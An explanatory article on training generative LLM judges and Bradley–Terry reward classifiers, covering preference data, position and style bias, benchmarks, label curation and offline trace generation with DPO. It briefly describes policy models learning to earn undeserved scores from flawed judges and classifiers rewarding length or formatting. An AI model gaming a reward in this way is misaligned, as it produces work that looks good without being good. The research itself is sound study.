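# Training generative LLM judges with offline preference classifiers before online reinforcement learning

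## What a generative LLM judge is and what it is trained on

A generative LLM judge is a large language model that reads a prompt and one or more responses to it, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict, which is either a choice between two responses or a score. Researchers make most of these judges by further training ordinary chat models on records of which response people preferred. Much of the literature calls them generative reward models. In the documentation of OpenJudge, an open-source toolkit for training judges, "judge model" and "reward model" mean the same thing.

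A program can check some answers without an LLM judge, by running tests on a piece of code or comparing the last line of a maths solution with the known result. But as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, these rule-based checkers depend on a ground-truth answer, and a travel blog post or a letter of condolence has none. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE have a similar limitation, because they measure how far a text overlaps with a reference text. People can judge open-ended writing, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, therefore had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, choose between chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. Its choices matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans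 matched each other.

Judges are used to evaluate models and to supply rewards during training. In evaluation, they rank finished models or check whether a new version improves on the last. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, known as the policy model, produces responses, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. A judge can provide the scores where no rule-based checker exists. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a generative judge for tasks without checkable answers.

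A judge's mistakes do more harm when it supplies rewards than when it evaluates models, where they distort a ranking. The policy model is trained on those rewards and may learn to produce whatever earns an undeserved score.

### One preference pair, scored in two ways

Judges are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 pairs, three to five people labelled each pair on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. The team then averaged the three labels that agreed most. Researchers can also create pairs without annotators. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta project, used pairs in which the rejected response answers a deliberately distorted version of the prompt.

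The example pair used from here on comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The prompt asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Response A lists economic crisis, social inequality under the Ancien Régime, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Response B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI's weak leadership, and adds that people were angry at the monarchy and wanted democracy like America's. The label marks A as better.

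A Bradley–Terry classifier, the standard older kind of reward model, takes the prompt with one response at a time and returns only a single number. If response A gets 2.0 and response B gets 1.0, A wins, and a formula turns the difference into a probability that a person would prefer A.

An example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how little a reader can learn from a reward model's scores. A publicly available reward model scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to the correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a version made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher score to the extra length, which is plausible but can't be determined from the scores alone.

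A generative judge produces more text to inspect. In the French Revolution example, the judge writes that both responses are factually correct but that A is better because its structure sets out several interconnected factors. The evaluation is the critique, the final "A" is the verdict, and the whole text is the trace. The verdict matches the label, but the human critique of the same pair gives a different reason, which is that B contains historical inaccuracies, such as attributing the revolution primarily to the king's weakness. If the human critique is right, the judge was wrong to call both responses factually correct, and someone who read only the verdict would have missed the error.

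### Two responses together, or one at a time

The judge in that example received both responses in one prompt, which is pairwise judging. A pointwise judge receives one response and scores it, so two responses can be compared only afterwards, by their scores. OpenJudge supports both methods. Its pointwise judges end their traces with a helpfulness score from 0 to 4, and its pairwise judges end theirs with a letter.

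Pairwise and pointwise judging both have drawbacks, which Zheng and colleagues described early. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ranking 16 responses by comparing every pair requires 120 comparisons, rather than 16 separate scores. Separate scores, however, may miss small differences between two good answers, and they tend to shift when the underlying judge model changes. Comparing every response with the same fixed reference, as *Step 3.5 Flash* does, avoids the rapid growth in comparisons. Pairwise labels can also train a pointwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues did this by having the judge score the two responses in each pair separately, from 0 to 10, and rewarding it when it gave the preferred response the higher score.

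Pairwise judges have position bias, meaning that their verdict depends on which response comes first in the prompt. Running the judge again with the responses swapped can reveal this bias. When Zheng and colleagues did this with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%.

Newer models still show position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare length-matched summaries of news articles, without allowing ties. The share of verdicts that changed when the order was swapped ranged from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1, in its worse prompt layout). Random verdicts would change 50% of the time. The models usually favoured the summary next to the article, so the direction of the bias changed with the prompt layout. The summaries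 were close to paraphrases of one another, and position should affect verdicts less when one summary is clearly better.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree, which doubles the compute. Zarei and colleagues also found that letting the judge answer "Equal" and having it reflect on each criterion cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. Pointwise judges don't have this problem because they score one response at a time. Some experiments report position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pairwise judge as correct only if it is right in both orders. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure instead of 50%, so the figures look low compared with ordinary accuracy.

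### What RewardBench and RM-Bench measure

Two test sets recur in this research. The older is RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), in which each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. A classifier gets a case right when it scores the chosen response higher, and a pairwise judge gets it right when it picks that response. Random guessing would score about 50%. The 2,985 cases in the four main categories cover ordinary chat, "chat hard" (trick questions and subtly wrong answers), safety (refusing dangerous requests but not harmless ones that sound alarming) and reasoning (maths and code). Papers commonly report the average over these four categories. The original leaderboard also counted a fifth group of older test sets at half weight, so its totals are not exactly comparable with later ones.

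By 2025 RewardBench had become much less useful for telling good models apart. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA noted that the best models scored above 95%, and that superficial features of the data can reveal the preferred response. In maths, for instance, the chosen responses put the result in a LaTeX box while the rejected ones put it under an "Answer" heading, so formatting alone can identify the winner. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, in which most tasks ask for the one right answer among four. Random guessing scores 25% on those tasks, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark.

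RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors and ignores style. GPT-4o wrote most of the responses, both right and wrong, so the writer's general quality is little help in telling them apart. Each response has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. One of the leading classifiers of 2024 scored 46.6% on these, which is below chance, although the best average over all nine comparisons was 70.1%. A year later, the NVIDIA team reached an average of 82.4% with classifiers trained on HelpSteer3-Preference.

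Both benchmarks check the verdict. Neither examines the critique, and a judge that wrote nonsense before a correct letter would get full marks.

### Labels without reasons

Preference pairs in the training data record which response was preferred and almost never why. This hardly matters for a classifier, which only has to learn to give each response a score. But a generative judge has to learn to write a critique, and most pairs don't include a correct one to learn from.

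Some preference datasets do include reasons written by humans. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released about 7,000 pairs with such reasons, which they believed to be the first open general-purpose dataset of this kind. Its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference, asked annotators for one or two sentences of justification each. Such data remain scarce because they are expensive. Of the 60,000 pairs that Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled to train a judge in *EnGRICH*, 12,000 had human critiques and 48,000 had only a label.

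Training a judge on the label alone does not ensure that its reasons are sound. The approach works tolerably well in mathematics, where a wrong derivation seldom produces the right number. But a pairwise verdict has only two possible values, so a judge can reach the right one by luck or for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how often this happens by comparing judges' critiques with human ones. Among correct verdicts, they counted the critique as flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small open judge from the RM-R1 family. These rates are uncertain because another language model did the comparing, and they may be too high because a critique could count as flawed for giving a sound reason the annotator had not mentioned. Even if the true rates were half as high, a reward for correct verdicts would regularly reinforce bad critiques.

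Training a judge on human-written reasons does not always make it more accurate. HelpSteer2-Preference trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the annotators' justifications followed by their choice, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench. A version trained to output only the choice scored 90.0. Perhaps a person's short explanation of a decision is a poor example of the reasoning needed to reach it.

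### From prompting to reinforcement learning

In 2023, researchers made the first LLM judges by prompting GPT-4 for a judgment, without any special training. Relying on a company's interface raised concerns about privacy and reproducibility, so in 2023 and 2024 several groups fine-tuned smaller open models on written judgments instead. The best known are JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that these judges rivalled the proprietary models on test data similar to their own training data but fell behind on other data. On RewardBench, JudgeLM-33B scored 66.6 and GPT-4o scored 86.7. Plain classifiers held most of the top places on that benchmark.

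Researchers began using reinforcement learning to train generative judges in 2025, after DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that rewarding correct final answers can improve a model's reasoning. *J1* and *Think-J* both applied this idea to judging. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues called reinforcement learning on preference labels the mainstream way to train a generative judge.

The offline stage covers all training on a fixed set of examples collected beforehand. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example texts, here finished traces, and usually direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a better and a worse trace for the same case. In the online stage, the current judge writes new traces, and each earns a reward, typically for a verdict that matches the label. The update then makes the better-rewarded traces more likely. The usual algorithm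 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several traces sampled for the same pair.

The argument for training offline first is that online training can only reinforce what the judge already produces at least sometimes. If every trace sampled for a pair ends in the wrong verdict, all the rewards are equal and, as Li and colleagues note, the learning signal vanishes. A short SFT stage can teach the judge to use the output format and evaluate the responses before choosing one.

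Training pipelines differ. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* went through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues started with SFT on 707 examples with traces written by DeepSeek-R1, then tried offline and online optimisation as alternatives rather than in sequence. Whitehouse and colleagues skipped the offline stage and began reinforcement learning from general-purpose Llama chat models.

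## How a Bradley–Terry classifier learns a score from preference pairs

Preference pairs contain no scores, so a Bradley–Terry classifier infers them from many recorded wins, much as a chess federation infers ratings from games. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952 for experiments in which people can choose between two things, such as roast pork from pigs on different diets, but have no scale for measuring either. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929, as Bradley acknowledged in *Paired Comparisons* (1982).

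Under the model, every item has a positive "worth", w. The probability that a person prefers item A to item B is A's share of their combined worth:

P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Bradley analyzed a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Fitting the model to all 372 comparisons gave versions 1 to 4 worths of 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so version 2 had an estimated 83% chance of beating version 1. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but their worths imply that version 3 would win about 62% of the time. Multiplying every worth by the same number changes none of these probabilities, so Bradley and Terry required the worths to add up to 1.

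### From a score difference to a loss

Reward models use the logarithm of the worth as the score, r. Replacing each worth with exp(r), and then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)), gives:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The last expression is the sigmoid of the score difference. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

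Training adjusts the classifier to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to minimise. The loss for one pair is therefore:

loss = −ln P(preferred over rejected) = −ln sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

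The gradient of this loss determines how much each pair changes the scores. If the classifier gives the labelled order probability p, the update raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected score, each with a gradient of size 1 − p, which is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong order. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, call this quantity the misalignment weight because it is largest for the pairs that the classifier has not yet learned.

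Suppose that early in training, the classifier gives the preferred response A in the French Revolution pair a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69, a loss of 0.37 and a gradient weight of 0.31. If an update could move the scores directly by that weight, A would rise to 1.51 and B would fall to 0.09, raising the probability to 0.81.

Now suppose the classifier had wrongly scored A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The probability of the labelled order would be 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the weight 0.69. The same kind of step would move A to 1.09 and B to 0.51, putting them in the right order. Real updates are much smaller and less direct, because they change the network's parameters, which also affect the scores of all other responses.

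| Preferred score | Rejected score | Probability of labelled order | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Direct preference optimisation applies the same loss to the probabilities of whole texts instead of to scores.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

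In the taste test, each version had its own worth, estimated from dozens of comparisons. Responses in preference datasets can't be scored this way. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast these datasets with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by having people vote between their answers. The Arena had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, and a newly written response has appeared in none. The classifier must therefore compute the score from the text, so that what it learns from one pair applies to others.

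Developers usually build the classifier from a pretrained language model. At each token (a word or part of a word), the model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer, the word-prediction head, converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this head with a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned coefficient and adds up the results to give one score. The new layer normally uses the hidden state at the final token, because only that one reflects the whole response.

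For each training pair, the network processes the prompt with the preferred response and, separately, with the rejected one. The loss is computed from the difference between the two scores, and its gradient updates the same parameters through both passes. Like a pointwise judge, the classifier sees one response at a time, so it avoids position bias but can't compare the two responses line by line. Once trained, it scores a response in a single pass without generating text, so it can score large numbers of responses with little compute. Some pipelines use these scores as labels for training generative judges.

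### A recipe from late 2025

In the NVIDIA report *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (December 2025) describe a classifier built this way from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion parameters. They trained it on 82,000 preference pairs, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 2e-6, which controls the size of each update. One pass through the data, or about 320 updates, worked better than several.

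More than half of the pairs came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, after the team dropped HelpSteer3 pairs in which neither response was clearly better. To generate the rest, the team had DeepSeek-V3 answer the original prompt and a stronger version of the same model answer a slightly off-topic rewrite of it. They labelled the weaker model's on-topic answer as preferred, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. They also tried asking strong models for answers with subtle errors, but that didn't work.

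Larger base models made better classifiers, with RewardBench scores rising from 92.0 at 7 billion parameters to 95.2 at 72 billion. Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, scored 46.4 in its thinking mode, which is below chance. With thinking turned off it scored 91.7, still below the 93.2 of the older Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The team suspects that Qwen3's training concentrated on maths and code at the expense of general human preferences. Starting from a model already trained on 15 million preference pairs helped early on, but the ordinary chat model had slightly overtaken it by the end.

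By default, OpenJudge uses the same batch size and learning rate with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but trains for three epochs. Wang and colleagues warn against choosing a classifier by its RewardBench score alone. Policy models trained with low-scoring classifiers were usually poor, but the highest-scoring classifier did not always produce the best policy model.

### What the size of a score means

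The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave every probability and loss unchanged, so the data doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt. An essay that scores 2.0 isn't necessarily better of its kind than a haiku that scores 1.0 on another prompt. The offsets are probably not completely arbitrary, since all prompts share one network, but the labels don't correct them. Keeping every response that scores above a fixed threshold is therefore risky. The offsets do no harm in GRPO, which removes them by subtracting the average score of the responses to the same prompt.

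Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the offsets relative to one another. Sun and colleagues found that such pairs trained better reward models than same-prompt pairs, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. But they used existing reward models as annotators, and these can score any response. People may not give consistent answers when asked, for example, whether a haiku is better than an essay on the French Revolution.

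The size of a gap has a precise meaning only under further assumptions, which Sun and colleagues set out. Each response must have a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between the two biases must follow a logistic distribution. A gap of 0.8 then means that 69% of annotators would prefer the first response. If the biases followed a normal distribution instead, as in Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, the same gap would mean 79%. Bradley reported that the two models give very similar results in applications, so it is rarely possible to tell from real data which is right. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model, under specific assumptions about distributions.

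Even when the assumptions hold, the gap measures how much people agree on which response is better, not how much better it is. Nearly every annotator might prefer a response that corrects a single wrong date, producing a large gap, while rewriting the whole answer in a different tone might split them evenly and produce no gap. HelpSteer3's annotators recorded whether a response was slightly or much better, but the basic loss counts both equally as wins.

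### Disagreement and cycles

The classifier can learn from preference data even when annotators disagree. If 69% of people prefer A and the data reflect that split, the average loss is lowest when A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, so the classifier learns the split. However, a single score can't represent who disagrees with whom.

The pork experiment of 1952 had this problem. Two judges each made 15 comparisons between three diets, ten of which included diet 1. The first judge chose diet 1 once, while the second chose it seven times and liked it best. Pooling their choices gave the three diets worths of 0.25, 0.43 and 0.33, which ranked diet 1 last. Training a reward model on pooled labels can hide a minority's preferences in the same way. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a policy model that always picks the higher-scoring answer will give short answers to everyone.

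Majority preferences can also be circular, even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two out of three annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To match those majorities, the score differences A − B, B − C, and C − A would each have to be about 0.69, but they must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so it captures none of the majority preferences.

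Bradley and Terry provided a way to detect such failures, which is to compare the model's predictions with the observed win rate for each pair of items. The model fitted the taste test well, and Bradley wrote that this was usual in his experience with food and consumer products. Where it didn't fit, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. The check requires several comparisons among the same three or more responses, which most preference datasets for language models don't include, and isolated pairs can't show how common cycles are.

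### Would the right order be enough?

Picking the best of several responses requires only their order, not the exact probabilities, so Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry loss is optional. Their alternative is to split up the pairs, label every preferred response a winner and every rejected one a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers one response at a time. The classifier's raw output is then used as the score.

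They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs with six base models and two datasets of helpful and harmless chat. Other reward models supplied the labels, so the team could control the error rate. To test a trained reward model, they sampled 500 responses to each prompt, kept the one it scored highest, and checked that choice with the reward model that had supplied the labels. The winner–loser classifier generally did better and lost less accuracy as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

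The result is useful, but it covers fewer cases than the argument does. Sun and colleagues trained small models on fixed numerical summaries of the texts, whereas *Nemotron-Cascade* fine-tuned a whole language model. Their simulated annotators also erred mostly on close calls, while real annotators can make systematic errors. Breaking up the pairs also discards information, because the better of two terrible responses still counts as a winner and the worse of two excellent ones as a loser.

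Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, not just their order. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. Both rank the responses in the same order, but GRPO bases its update on how far each score is from the group average. The middle response is exactly average under the first model, so the update leaves it alone, but it is well below average under the second, so the update makes it less likely.

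### Label noise, style and overfitting

Wrong labels do more damage than their share of the data suggests, because the gradient weight is largest when the classifier's scores contradict the label. If a classifier has correctly learned to score one kind of response 3 points above another, a correctly labelled pair of this kind has a weight of 0.05 and a mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.95. The gradient from one mislabelled pair is therefore about as large as the gradient from 20 correctly labelled pairs combined, and it points in the opposite direction.

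A classifier can also reduce its loss by using any feature that predicts the labels, even if it is unrelated to quality. OpenJudge's documentation illustrates its data format with a question about the benefits of exercise. The preferred answer begins "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health", and the rejected one is "Exercise is good for you." The preferred answer is more informative, but it is also longer. If most pairs are like this one, the labels can't show which property matters.

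On RM-Bench, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, one of the best open classifiers before mid-2025, chose the correct answer 92.1% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style. Its accuracy fell to 54.0% when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that smaller classifiers relied more on style than larger ones. Policy models trained with the smaller classifiers also lost more of their apparent improvement once the evaluation corrected for style.

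The classifier overfits partly because the loss never reaches zero, so widening the score gap for a pair with one label always lowers it. Bradley described the same problem in small experiments. If one group of items beats another every time, the fitted worths of the losing group fall to zero, which corresponds to a score of minus infinity. Nearly every pair in a preference dataset is similarly one-sided because it has a single recorded winner. Only similar pairs with opposite labels limit the gap, and even they don't if the network can memorise individual pairs. Stopping after one epoch is a simple precaution, since the classifier then never trains on the same pair twice.

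### Cleaning up the labels

Researchers have tried to fix these problems by changing the loss or the architecture. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) found that several such changes to a 27-billion-parameter classifier brought no consistent gain across benchmarks. They kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and curated the training data instead. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

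The team at the AI company Skywork collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. Simply combining datasets doesn't help much. A classifier trained on all the popular public sets averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, while one trained on the best single set averaged 69.4.

Human annotators first checked labels using search engines and code execution. They could consult language models but made the final decisions themselves. The team then trained a classifier on labels from language models and tested it against the human labels. They looked in the unchecked pool for eight pairs similar to each human-labelled pair that the classifier got wrong, and for three similar to a pair that it got right with a probability of 0.69. Language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds of this process produced about a million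 pairs.

The rest of the work was automatic. If the best classifier so far predicted a pair's original label, the pair could stay. Otherwise, language models judged it again. A second classifier, trained only on human-checked labels, provided another test. About 26 million pairs remained, and the team used them to train eight classifiers with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

Several experiments on earlier versions of the data indicate what made the difference:

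- Adding 12 million uncurated pairs produced a classifier no better than the one the team had started with. With curation, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter classifier to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.
- After eight rounds, the uncurated data gave an average benchmark score of 72.2. Filtering by language models and a classifier, without human help, raised it to 74.2, and filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and putting them back brought it to 83.0.
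- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting classifier from 71.0 to 71.4, which is too small a gain to distinguish from differences between the batches of data. With written guidelines for each pair the score reached 72.1, and with search and other tools it reached 74.2.

The last comparison is perhaps the most useful for anyone planning to collect labels. Human attention alone helped very little, and most of the gain came from giving people a way to check facts.

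Curation also made the classifiers much less dependent on style. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, Skywork's previous classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.3%, and the new one of the same size scored 86.5%. The data alone doesn't explain the new score, since a Qwen3 model of equal size reached only 70.1% after training on the same pairs. The improvement carried over to policy training. Llama models trained with the new 8-billion-parameter classifier averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for those trained with Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter classifier.

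When people checked a sample of the automatic decisions, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. Some of the remaining disagreement may reflect taste rather than error. A filter that removes pairs whose labels contradict a classifier's predictions will remove honest minority preferences along with mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded pairs were probably sound and that their guidelines may underrepresent minority views. One score may fit the curated data so well partly because curation removed preferences that didn't match it.

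## The offline stage: writing reasons for known verdicts and training on them

Most preference pairs come without reasons, so developers need reasoning traces before they can fine-tune a generative judge. Li and colleagues extract reusable criteria from the few human critiques available, but a language model usually has to write the reasons. Developers can have a stronger model judge each pair, let the judge write its own traces, or show a model the correct verdict and ask for reasons that support it.

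### Traces from a stronger model

The simplest method, called rejection sampling, is to have a stronger model judge each pair without seeing the label, then drop every reasoning trace that ends in the wrong verdict. *Libra* (2025), a project on judging answers to reasoning problems, applied this method to traces from DeepSeek-R1 and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on those whose verdicts matched the labels.

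A bad trace can still pass this filter by luck. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Writing-Zero* to train a creative-writing judge at Alibaba. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 pairs of responses, each in both orders, and kept a pair only if Claude scored the preferred response higher both times. This also removed verdicts that depended on position, since Claude had favoured the first response in about 60% of cases. Half the pairs passed, which gave 1,000 examples across both orders, and the team fine-tuned the judge on them for one epoch before reinforcement learning.

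Rejection sampling removes some mislabelled pairs along with the bad traces. But it also removes pairs that are hard for the stronger model, and the judge might learn the most from those.

### Traces from the judge itself

Two papers from 2024 showed that a judge could learn from its own traces. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) adapted STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), in which a model attempts each problem and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 general preference pairs.

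SFT on the correct traces did not improve the judge's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for the untrained model. The team then matched wrong traces with correct traces for the same pair and trained with DPO. Accuracy rose to 73.9%, about the same as that of a Bradley–Terry classifier trained on the same data. On RewardBench, the DPO judge scored 81.9, compared with 77.8 for the untrained model.

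Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, found the same contrast with their judge, Con-J, and offered an explanation. The judgment "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for some pairs, and the reverse is correct for others. A model that only imitates correct judgments may learn their shared wording without learning when each applies. Contrasting a correct judgment with a wrong one for the same pair shows the model which applies there.

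Mahan and colleagues also tried SFT on traces from other models. Trained on GPT-4's traces, the Llama judge did worse than without training, scoring 62.9% on UltraFeedback and 69.6 on RewardBench. Two more rounds of training on its own traces raised these scores to 71.7% and 78.3. The team concluded that a judge learns better from traces it could have written itself. Their other results fit this conclusion less well. Training on traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced a good RewardBench score of 77.1, but two more rounds on the judge's own traces lowered it to 63.4.

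### Showing a model the verdict

Sampling produces a contrast only if the judge is sometimes right and sometimes wrong about the same pair. Ye and colleagues sampled eight traces per pair from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and for some pairs all eight gave the same verdict. They therefore also prompted the model with hints about which response was better, using a true hint to get a correct trace and a false hint to get a wrong one. This let them build a contrast for any pair.

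The hints raised accuracy from 61.3% to 72.4% on text-creation tasks and from 77.4% to 85.0% in maths, but by only two points in code. Without DPO, Con-J's accuracy stayed within two points of the untrained model's in all three domains.

Hints can also produce poor reasons. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter judge at DeepSeek on a mixture of hinted and unhinted traces. They noticed that the hinted ones sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. The hinted traces were still useful, since leaving them out lowered the fine-tuned judge's average score across several benchmarks from 68.8 to 68.0. Leaving out the unhinted traces lowered it further, to 67.4, and leaving out both lowered it to 66.1.

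### Think-J's 707 examples

Huang and colleagues at Alibaba developed Think-J, which uses traces first from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then from a model that is given the verdict. The team began with 10,000 pairs from Skywork's curated preference data. They had judge models assess each pair three times and kept the 1,496 pairs on which at least one attempt failed. Merging prompts with nearly the same meaning left 870 pairs, and filtering for accuracy left 707.

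R1 writes a long deliberation followed by a short explanation of its conclusion. In one example, the task is to summarise in three words a text about someone who wants to make a career of taking creative photos. The candidates are "Find creative photos" and "Pictures capture moments". R1 compares them repeatedly, then explains in a few sentences that the first is better because it keeps the idea of creativity. Huang and colleagues deleted the deliberation and trained only on the explanation, reasoning that one decisive point is enough for most judgments. This clipping reduced the computation needed for later training and seems to have improved accuracy. After offline training, a Llama judge that had started from clipped traces scored 83.2 on RewardBench, compared with 81.4 for one that had started from full traces.

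SFT on the 707 examples alone raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 68.8 to 76.5 on RewardBench and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 77.4 to 80.0. Most of the improvement was in the "chat hard" category, where Llama rose from 44.7 to 67.1 and Qwen from 56.9 to 75.2. Qwen's scores for ordinary chat and reasoning fell.

The team's comparisons suggest that the quality of the data source mattered more than careful selection of examples. Llama scored 75.4 after training on 1,000 random pairs from the Skywork data, and 76.1 with 1,000 pairs it had previously judged wrongly. With 1,000 random pairs from Chatbot Arena, whose labels are noisier, it scored 68.3, slightly less than with no training. Results were also much worse when the traces were written by DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, instead of R1.

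### A critic that writes the opposing trace

For the main offline training, the team used HelpSteer2-Preference and, in separate runs, HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset. They treated both as having labels but no reasons. To supply the reasons, they trained a second model, called the critic, on the same 707 examples as the judge. The judge receives the prompt and two responses, then writes reasons and a verdict. The critic is also told which response is better, so it learns to write reasons for a given verdict.

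The name is confusing because in reinforcement learning "critic" already refers to a value model, which estimates how much reward to expect so that the algorithm can determine whether an outcome was better or worse than usual. Think-J's critic writes text instead, and the team uses it only to produce training data.

The procedure has three steps:

1. The judge assesses a training pair and writes a trace.
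2. If the verdict is right, the critic writes a trace for the wrong verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the critic writes a trace for the right one.
3. The trace with the right verdict becomes the chosen trace, and the other becomes the rejected one.

Suppose the judge correctly prefers response A in the French Revolution pair. The critic, told that B is better, might write that B names a clear central cause while A only lists factors. If the judge had preferred B, the critic might have written that B exaggerates the king's personal role. Either way, the team gets one chosen and one rejected trace, even for a pair the judge would get right a hundred times in a row.

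The two models write unequal shares of the chosen traces, which may be a weakness. If the judge is right three times out of four, it writes three quarters of the chosen traces and the critic writes three quarters of the rejected ones. Training could then partly teach the judge to avoid the critic's phrasing. Both models learned from the same examples, so their styles should be similar, but any remaining difference would be a shortcut for telling chosen traces from rejected ones.

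### DPO as a Bradley–Terry classifier over traces

Huang and colleagues train the judge on these trace pairs with a combination of SFT and DPO. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a way to learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It compares the model in training with a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before DPO began. Let π(t) be the probability that the current judge writes trace t for a given case, and π_ref(t) the probability that the reference model writes it. DPO gives the trace a score:

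s(t) = β × ln(π(t) / π_ref(t))

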